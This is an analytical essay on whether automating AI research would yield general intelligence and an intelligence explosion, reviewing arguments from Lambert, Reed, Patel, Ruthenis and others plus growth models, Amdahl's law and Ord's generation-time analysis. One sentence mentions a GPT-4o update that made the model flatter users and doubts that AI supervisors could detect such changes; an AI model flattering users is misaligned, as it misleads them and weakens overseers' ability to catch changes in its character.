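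His argument works well against the idea that every advance takes genius, but it is less convincing as a case that AI research does not need general intelligence. Even if 99% of the work is engineering, the other 1% could account for a large share of the progress. The engineers in Clark's cycle are also generally intelligent people, and working out why a scaled-up system broke may take more of that intelligence than the word "engineering" suggests. The chicken-and-egg problem becomes serious only if the cycle stops working before it produces an AI that can invent its own paradigms, and nobody knows whether that will happen.

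### Messy research and partial automation

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Tülu 3, argues that research is too messy to automate in this way. His 2025 Interconnects article, *State of play of AI progress*, was partly a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI agents dramatically speed up AI research. Lambert points out that AlphaGo far surpassed people at a game where nothing outside the board mattered and the rules determined the winner. AI research has no such boundaries. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes start large, risky training runs on little more than a hunch.

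His best example comes from Tülu 3, where his team found that a small set of artificial examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. Nobody was aiming for this, so a system that optimised a single score would have had no particular reason to try those examples. He also mentions an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and doubts that AI supervisors could notice such a change in a model's character. He does not expect companies to hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to automated researchers, since they already have too little.

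Most of Lambert's argument concerns judgement and experience, not breadth. A system could develop superb intuitions about training data and still be unable to run a restaurant. The argument supports the competence claim only if such intuitions require general intelligence. It is better evidence that automating AI research will take a long time.

A commenter on Lambert's post defended *AI 2027* by arguing that it does not assume fast programming is enough. The scenario has two stages, a "superhuman coder" that automates engineering and then a "superhuman AI researcher" that also handles the messy parts of research. *AI 2027* estimates that people working without AI help would need about five years to get from the first stage to the second, but that superhuman coders would make AI research about five times faster. The commenter preferred an estimate of three times faster, and thought the unaided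 work would take three to ten years.

These guesses give a range from about seven months (three years of work at five times the normal speed) to three years and four months (ten years of work at three times the normal speed). In both cases, AI that can replace researchers arrives sooner because of earlier AI that falls well short of doing so.

The commenter also suggested two ways to train research judgement. A company can reward an AI for proposing ideas that measurably improve a small model, or ask an AI to predict the results of training runs and then check its predictions. Both methods let a company score parts of research judgement, but they work best for small, quick experiments, and Lambert's point about hunches applies mainly to large ones.

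Even if the last tenth of AI research requires general intelligence, narrow AI that does the other nine-tenths could help researchers build a general system sooner, without ever replacing them. But the calculation above assumes that the speed-up applies to whatever work remains. If that work consists of forming intuitions about data or waiting for a new paradigm, faster coding may barely shorten it.

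### The range of skills in a research job

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people overestimate how much of a scientist's job is abstract reasoning. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, ranked by importance, and judged that six of them, including writing papers and grant applications, needed only linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks.

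Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that require only abstract reasoning, those that also require complex computer use, and those that require a physical presence. Much of the work required more than abstract reasoning. They conclude that to automate research fully, AI would probably have to operate computers independently, coordinate with human teams, manage very complex projects over long periods and handle physical equipment. An AI with all these abilities could also do many routine jobs. They therefore expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully automates research.

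If a job has enough different parts, anything that can do the whole job is already fairly general. This is a different kind of argument from the others, and it does not depend on any mysterious creative ability.

Medical scientists, however, are a poor model for AI researchers. Several of the tasks that count most heavily against automation involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, which AI researchers don't handle. Both jobs do require people to plan and direct studies, work with others and keep a long project on course. Those abilities are useful in many office jobs, so the argument still has some force, but it is weaker without the laboratory tasks.

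*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to think that AI research will be automated early, even compared with other remote jobs. AI researchers are expensive, so it would pay to replace them even if the first capable systems cost a lot to run. Few rules require a human to do the work. Greater cognitive ability also seems to make more of a difference in research than in most jobs.

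An AI could become useful in research while it was still too unreliable for many ordinary jobs, because research can tolerate more mistakes. A researcher who has nine bad ideas and one excellent one may be very valuable if the bad ones can be tested with few resources, whereas a surgeon who fails one time in ten is dangerous. This weakens Erdil and Barnett's expectation that routine work will be automated first. The argument applies less well to final training runs, where a single mistake could waste months.

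Salaries and regulation help to predict where companies will *use* AI first, but the competence claim concerns what an AI must be *able* to do. A company might build a general system and put all its copies to work on AI research. To outsiders, it would look as though AI had mastered research first, even though the system could have done the other jobs all along. The order in which AI takes over jobs is therefore poor evidence about whether AI research is AGI-hard.

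### An example: how Chinchilla corrected the scaling laws

Research on how to divide a training budget illustrates where general intelligence might be needed. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed budget, a company can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

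In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised using most of any extra computation to train a larger model. They said that a company with ten times the computation should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that model size and the amount of text should instead grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

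DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, tested this at full scale by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives similar training budgets of about 5 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher, and needed much less computation to run because it was smaller.

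The work divides into six steps.

| Step | What it required | Could a narrow system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to re-test an accepted rule | A sense of where a costly mistake might be hiding | Disputed |
| Suggest what might be wrong with it | Knowledge of training methods | Probably |
| Design three separate ways to find the best balance | Statistics and experimental design | Probably |
| Train more than 400 models | Engineering and many chips | Yes |
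| Fit curves and extrapolate to larger models | Statistics | Yes |
| Spend a Gopher-sized budget on the answer | Judgement about an expensive, uncertain project | Disputed |

The history suggests that the second step depended more on careful measurement than on insight. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the error in Kaplan's result to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly a model's training updates shrink. They thought Kaplan's team had distorted its comparisons by using the same schedule for long and short training runs. In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and traced the error to three other causes, including how Kaplan's team had counted computation in the model's last layer. They found that matching the schedule to the length of the run was not essential.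 Hoffmann's team at DeepMind had found a better rule without fully understanding what was wrong with the old one.

The two remaining decisions, about what was worth the money, required good judgement about AI research but no skill at law, medicine or diplomacy. The dispute is over whether such judgement can exist without general intelligence. A defender of the competence claim could argue that this judgement draws on a lifetime of noticing how people fool themselves. A company without much judgement could instead re-test every accepted rule. That would also have found the mistake, but checking fifty rules to find one bad one would mean paying for fifty studies.

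In cases like this, judgement and compute can partly replace each other, so the practical question is how much compute a narrow system would waste for lack of judgement. We can't conclude the same about inventions like the transformer from this example, because Chinchilla improved an existing method and we already know which rule was wrong. But human researchers, who have general intelligence, still followed Kaplan's rule for two years and trained several of the largest models of the time on too little text.

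## Whether better AI research would produce general ability

Suppose a company builds a system that does all of its AI research better than people could, but cannot yet run a hospital ward or negotiate a contract. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the system's research would soon close that gap. How soon depends on whether the system lacks a training method, which it could look for using only the data centre, or experience, which it may have to collect from real hospitals and negotiations as they happen.

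### The argument from practice

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that lack of experience is the main obstacle. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He thinks an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the benchmarks. He accepts that superintelligence is possible but doubts that automating AI research would bring it quickly.

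Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practise. He notes that models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam were nowhere near ready to practise law and kept losing at tic-tac-toe. If they were accumulating a single all-purpose intelligence, these abilities should have risen together. He also notes that companies add new skills by buying reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Mechanize, which sells them, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed weakness.

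Reed adds that companies cannot let their models practise most jobs because they lack the data. The internet has plenty of writing about work but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is itself the product. For most other jobs, training on existing text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model trained this way can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion and still play it badly.

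Reed argues that even algorithms that could learn from far less data would achieve nothing on tasks with no relevant data. He asks how far AI would have got at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that progress would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other jobs now lack data in the same way.

Reed does not expect simulated practice to fill the gap either. Researchers who do not understand a skill cannot tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark, and a "become president" benchmark would be a much worse test of the ability to win elections. Reed also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that customers and competitors reveal what they want only when they act, so no simulator, however intelligent,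 could contain that information in advance. He compares this to preparing for weeks for a twelve-hour board game, only for his opponents to make the preparation worthless within about five minutes.

Reed concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy and persuade customers to share the resulting data. They could also recreate parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras, but that would be slow and expensive too. Either way, the world would get more warning than if AI research accelerated in secret, because superhuman ability in most fields would come only after a long period of visible use.

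### How much practice a good learner needs

The claim that the relevant data amount to zero is too strong. A new restaurant manager may never have managed anything, but knows a good deal about food, money and other people, and is often competent within months. Whatever carries over from the rest of that person's life is relevant data. Language models are trained on far more text than any restaurant manager has read, so their difficulty may be that too little of it carries over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, the human brain shows that a much better way of learning exists, and human or automated AI researchers could look for it.

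Reed also considers whether automated researchers could invent a superb method of *continual learning* (learning on the job, as people do), so that the system could pick up everything else after it left the data centre. He doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on, like those evolution had. But the example of evolution also weakens his argument, because human brains evolved through problems such as finding food and getting along with neighbours, yet they can learn patent law. A learning method can therefore work far outside the problems it was selected on. Nobody knows whether games, code, mathematics and simulated offices are varied enough to select such a method.

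Hayek's point also gives Reed's argument less support than it needs. Human managers can't know in advance what customers will buy either. A superintelligent manager would have to find out by trying, but it might need fewer attempts.

Suppose people need to do ten six-month projects in a row to master a trade, which takes five years. A system that learned as much from one project as people learn from ten would need six months. Ten copies that learned no faster than people would also need six months if they worked side by side and pooled their experience. Extra copies would not help if each project depended on the result of the last, as when chemists redesign a drug after a failed trial. Reed's argument therefore makes some delay likely, but the delay could be months in one field and many years in another.

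### Pooled experience and general methods

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel described a different kind of intelligence explosion, based on pooled experience, on his podcast's website. AI systems could not then build up experience on the job, and Patel thought this made them unusable as real employees. Once they could, he expected something like "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a model would learn different jobs across the economy and the AI company would combine what they had learned. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel's claim that this could happen even with no more algorithmic progress.

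An explosion of this kind would result from deployment rather than precede it, so it fits Reed's argument, and Reed cites Patel as having already proposed a version of that argument. The explosion might also slow down as it went on. Patel later suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing important that the others had missed.

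In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still saw the companies' behaviour as a reason for doubt. They were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach had no future if the companies were close to a system that learned like a person.

By November 2026 he had changed his mind, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that automated AI research would produce so much progress in one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that AI has begun to automate proof but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions, and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks a tireless search through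 combinations of known ideas will be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, because companies care more about whether a training method works than about whether anyone understands why.

That is a reason to expect AI to master AI research early, but it doesn't explain why general ability would follow. Patel addresses that question in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), arguing that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the method now helps in many other fields. Improving a method on one easily scored task may therefore also improve it on tasks the researchers never looked at.

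Patel also thinks that researchers can score general progress directly, by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. The video game test is a good answer to Reed, because researchers could use it to compare methods of continual learning without deploying them in the economy. But a game gives quick, clear feedback, which most jobs don't, and predicting text is the kind of ability that Reed distinguishes from doing the work. Cindy Wu, one of the critics whom Patel answers, thinks that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into scores that a system cannot game.

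Reed and Patel largely agree on the facts about data but draw opposite conclusions. Reed cites analyses which found that models now get more from the same computation because of better data more than better algorithms. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, reached a similar result when they compared the effects of training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. But the datasets improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. Machine learning researchers do that work, not doctors or lawyers, and an automated researcher could presumably do it too. The comparison covers only pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, so it is weak evidence about jobs that have left no written record to filter.

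Patel expects one year of automated research to match the progress from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to GPT-6. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but could not replace his video editor. Even so, it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. The comparison makes broad improvement believable, but it doesn't show that research alone would produce it. Between those two models, companies also bought far more chips, paid experts to write training examples and watched many customers use their products.

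### Whether current methods lead to general intelligence

Thane Ruthenis argues in an autumn 2026 comment in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that a company could have all the data it wanted and still be using the wrong methods. Ruthenis accepts that AI can become superhuman at the kind of research AI companies do now, because it is easy to check whether a change improves a model's scores. But in Ruthenis's view, automation would only help companies get sooner the results their present methods would have produced anyway, so if people using those methods would never have reached general superintelligence, automated researchers using them won't either.

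Ruthenis thinks the methods fall short because no source of progress is both broad and easy to speed up. Larger models are better at nearly everything, but companies cannot enlarge them much faster than they already do. Better data also help, but skilled people have to produce them. Training on tasks with automatically checked answers can continue more or less without limit, but it improves only the skills practised and may damage others. Ruthenis also thinks better algorithms have contributed little.

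*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 forum post, imagines such a process ending in a system that can do in hours what would take a person a thousand years, provided the task resembles its training, but that still has trouble subtracting 9.11 from 9.9 and never has a new idea. The post gives the more dramatic versions of this scenario a probability of only 5%, because its author doubted that language models could automate even their own improvement. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects a milder outcome. He thinks models will become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together, which will make experiments far easier. But he does not expect those experiments to make models "dramatically different in nature".

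One of the weaker premises here is that people have to produce the data. Artificial text was among the main improvements that Patel and Han found. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also suggest that companies may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly. They expect models to generate their own data by interacting with simulations and with the real world. The need for real-world interaction partly supports Reed, who says companies cannot avoid it. They also think it may be just as likely that current methods will reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

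The argument also depends on automated researchers failing to invent better methods. Ruthenis agrees that if they could invent them, the limits of today's methods might soon stop mattering. The evidence that they can't comes from mathematics, where Ruthenis describes AI's results so far as laborious constructions out of known pieces, mostly counterexamples. Ruthenis applies this description even to the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The description was already too narrow for the results of 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. This result is not a counterexample, although a proof can also consist of known pieces.

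However, known ideas may be enough. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because several had already seen what its central mechanism was good for. A commenter replying to Ruthenis predicts that companies will use their automated researchers to extend current methods, especially in memory and continual learning, where progress may not require a major breakthrough.

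Even if AI does need a new paradigm, the wait might be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *t* years can be expected to last about *t* more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that the wait ends within *x* years is *x* ÷ (*t* + *x*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important idea is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%, within nine years, and 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The rule uses almost no information about AI, so it is more useful as a reason not to be confident in a long delay than as a forecast. It also doesn't show whether the next big idea will be the one that general intelligence requires.

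### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They say that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use checkable tasks. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

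An automated researcher might widen this gap. If a company trained it mainly on research tasks with clear scores, and the researcher judged its successors by similar scores, those successors would improve quickly at mathematics and coding but more slowly at teaching or diplomacy.

Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish what AI can do from what it changes. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still took years. They treat the trials as an obstacle to AI's benefits and want to know how to make them faster. But slow trials would also limit how good AI becomes at designing drugs, because it has to learn from their results.

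The gap would matter less if practice on checkable tasks also improved other skills. Reed wrote in May 2026 that companies had been training models this way for well over a year and that he had seen no compelling evidence of broad gains. The spread of reasoning models beyond mathematics is some evidence against him. Successive versions of Claude have also become better at the video game Pokémon, apparently without specific training on it. But they may have practised on other games or on general computer use, the internet is full of guides to Pokémon, and the game stops players from straying far off course. Companies change many things between one model and the next, so it is rarely clear which part of the training caused an improvement.

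### Neglect, and a test that would settle it

A simpler reason AI may lag outside coding is that companies have not tried very hard to improve it there. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research, and has little reason to automate anything else yet except to raise or earn money. Progress on AI research speeds up all later work, so it makes sense to leave unrelated skills until further acceleration becomes difficult. Paleka therefore expects automation to feel more abrupt to a teacher or a novelist than to an AI researcher. He also predicts that, for a year or two, public models will perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

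If he is right, much of Reed's evidence is weaker, since a model might play Dominion badly only because nobody had taught it the game. But Paleka does not expect general ability to appear by itself. Between about 2019 and 2023, training on text from the whole internet improved models broadly without anyone targeting particular skills. He thinks such broad gains are less likely now, because the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to one another. Automated researchers would still have to take on many jobs separately, and could do so quickly only if they could get the data.

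AI's uneven abilities today are consistent with all of these explanations. Evidence to distinguish them would come when a company set its automated researchers to work on a field it had neglected.

| Why AI is weak in the field | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Neglect (Paleka) | Existing methods and data would be enough for quick progress |
| Poor learning methods (Patel) | A better method would help in many fields at once, including some that nobody had worked on |
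| Missing experience (Reed) | Scores on internal tests would rise, but real performance would improve only with real use |
| Limits of current methods (Ruthenis) | The checkable parts of the work would improve greatly and the rest much less |

The most useful measurement would be how much real practice each new generation of AI needs to learn an occupation it wasn't trained for. Researchers could give a system and some human newcomers the same real cases and compare how soon each became competent. If the practice needed fell sharply from one generation to the next while the company kept its systems out of the wider economy, better AI research would be producing general ability and Reed would be wrong. He would be right if the need for practice hardly changed even as internal scores soared.

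A company could try something similar before AI research is fully automated. Another reply to Ruthenis proposes training a model on everything except a deep subject such as general relativity, giving it one textbook on that subject, and then asking it to do the work of a competent graduate research assistant. Doctoral students regularly do the equivalent. The test is expensive because the company would have to train a model from scratch to be sure that the training data excluded the subject.

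Video games would be a cheaper but less decisive test of general ability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games store, in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

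## What growth models say about the feedback loop

Economists use standard growth models to describe research in which each advance makes the next one harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers just to keep up the same rate of progress. Automated AI research would differ because each advance would also enlarge the research workforce. Economists use growth models to compare these two effects and see which is stronger.

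### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *A* is software quality, for example algorithmic efficiency.
- *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *E* is research effort, counted in researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
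- *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the speed of progress in percentage terms:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. To prevent this, a company has to keep hiring.

Under full automation, the workforce grows without any hiring, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a fixed number. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives

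growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

Since k^λ is constant, the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as the software improves. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1.

The ratio r is also the number of times software quality can double, without progress slowing down, for each doubling of research effort. Under full automation, each doubling of software quality also doubles research effort. If r is 1.5, the next software doubling requires only two-thirds of a doubling in effort to keep the same pace, so it comes sooner. If r is 0.5, it requires two doublings in effort but only one is available, so it takes longer.

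The step from *A* to *E* is simplest when software improvements provide more copies of the same researcher. When the improvements produce better researchers instead, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, which they call a "potentially questionable" assumption.

### Seventeen months or eight years

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues average historical estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The ratio r is then about 1.39, and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

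They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, and add up the nine doublings with the formula for a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

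The estimates of r are very uncertain, however. For one of the three areas, the 90% interval starts at about 0.73. If r is that low and β is still 1.01, λ is also about 0.73 and λ − β is about −0.28, so each doubling takes 21% longer than the last.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.6 months |
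| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 11.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 20.8 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 40.5 months | 98 months |

Software becomes 512 times better in all three cases, but the time this takes ranges from less than a year and a half to more than eight years.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the separate values of λ and β. The λ in this example is unusually high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, which means each researcher would become more productive as more were added. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the more usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. If r were still 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster with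 a λ of 1, and 44 months with a λ of 0.5.

An r below 1 does not rule out a dramatic burst either. The example starts from today's pace, which human researchers set, so it leaves out the jump in the workforce when automated researchers arrive. Suppose the workforce became ten times larger overnight, with r at 0.73. Progress would immediately be about 5.4 times faster, then gradually slow. Nine doublings would take about 18 months, almost the same as in the accelerating example, but by then progress would be back to roughly today's pace and still slowing. For the first year and a half, it would be hard to tell from the total gain alone which of the two was happening.

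### Using a huge workforce

The equation also handles sudden jumps in the workforce poorly. If the company in the 17-month example suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers, progress would become nearly 16,000 times faster (1,000^1.4), and the first doubling would take about 12 minutes.

The equation gives such absurd results because it allows any speed of progress with enough researchers. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects to this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, usually over several rounds, with each round depending on the last.

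AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs in parallel but do not necessarily shorten each run. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find, so only a limited number can work usefully at the same time.

Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps people or machines divide up research and put the results back together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves:

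- If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual condition on r still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology it serves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Historical estimates of r do not show which of these is right, because the number of researchers has never grown fast enough to test the limit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have checked such equations mainly against growth of a few percent a year. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This experiment would be fairly cheap and would show how much of the theoretical workforce of millions a company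 could use.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers share knowledge so easily that far more of them might be able to work together than human researchers can. But copies of one model also share the same biases. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

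His limit applies to the *number* of researchers, so a company could partly get around it by running fewer copies that were cleverer or faster.

### The time around the loop

If the 17-month example continues for another two months, software quality becomes infinite, because the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. On a graph, the curve approaches but never crosses a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote or a singularity.

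Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He shows that the infinity results partly from treating improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. But a company improves its AI in steps, each of which involves designing a change, training or adjusting a model, and putting the result to work. Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*.

If each step takes at least three months, there are at most four steps a year. Each step brings a finite gain, so the total after any number of years is finite. To reach infinity by a particular date, a company would have to complete infinitely many steps first, so the time per step would have to approach zero.

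The time each step takes would also have to shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first step takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The steps never take more than two years in total, however many there are, so a singularity is possible. If they instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit and the singularity never arrives. Ord proves that this condition doesn't depend on how much each step achieves, so quite small gains per step are enough if the step times shrink quickly, and even enormous gains are not enough if they shrink too slowly.

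He considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. A better method for the main training run takes months to put into practice. The ninth doubling in the 17-month example takes about 16 days, much less than a three-month training run. Progress that fast would require each run to deliver several doublings, or most improvements to work on existing models.

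Growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity. If each three-month step squared a system's efficiency, a system that started at 2 would reach 65,536 within a year. Ord says that once a model includes the time each step takes, the default is growth that is faster than exponential but never approaches a vertical line.

On one path that Ord finds plausible, progress is exponential at first, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a high but steady rate until the technology approaches some limit. This path would still count as an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

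His results also make r less useful as a warning sign. A measurement of r covers only the period when someone measures it, but whether growth explodes depends on the whole path that follows. Ord counts a value above 1 as evidence for an explosion, though limited evidence, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times as well. (Ord's own *r* is a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

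### Work that AI cannot do

The basic equation assumes that AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. The other 10 days consist of decisions or discussions that nobody can speed up.

| How much faster AI does its part | AI's part | The rest | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 days | 10 days | 19 days | 5.3 times |
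| 100 times | 0.9 days | 10 days | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Instantly | 0 days | 10 days | 10 days | 10 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific research in general. If AI can do a share *f* of the work *S* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S), which can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f). Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 times to 100.

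The limit assumes that the remaining work can't be sped up or avoided. This assumption is often too strict, because extra experiments can partly replace good judgement. The economist Benjamin Jones shows in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on any field depends on how strong such bottlenecks are, what share of tasks AI performs, and how productive it is at them.

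*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which tasks can partly substitute for one another and people move to the tasks AI cannot do. If AI labour were practically unlimited, automating 90% of tasks could raise research capacity up to about 370-fold with the paper's chosen value for substitutability (0.61, where 0 means tasks cannot substitute for one another at all), or up to about 27-fold with a value of 0.3. The effect of automating 90% of tasks could therefore range from a useful speed-up to an explosion, depending on a value that is hard to measure.

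The share of tasks that only people can do also shrinks as AI improves. In Tadepalli's model it never reaches zero, but progress can accelerate indefinitely if two conditions hold. AI has to become more *efficient* quickly enough, so that the same chips do more research. Otherwise, as AI takes on more tasks, a fixed amount of computation is spread across them. AI also has to become more *capable* quickly enough to do a larger share of the tasks, or a huge AI workforce will have to wait for people to finish the rest.

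Each condition has its own r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain numbers at random. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. This suggests that the common worry about tasks AI cannot do may be less serious than the worry that ideas for making AI more efficient will run out.

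But 49% is not the real-world probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model counts only the computation that runs automated researchers and leaves out possible shortages of computation for experiments and training. It also assumes that the share of tasks that only humans can do will keep shrinking at a steady rate. If the last tasks require general intelligence and today's methods do not lead to it, that share could stop shrinking at 5%, however fast it fell before.

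### Loops through chips and money

Automated researchers could improve other technologies besides software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several kinds of research, where progress in one makes the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would run more automated researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

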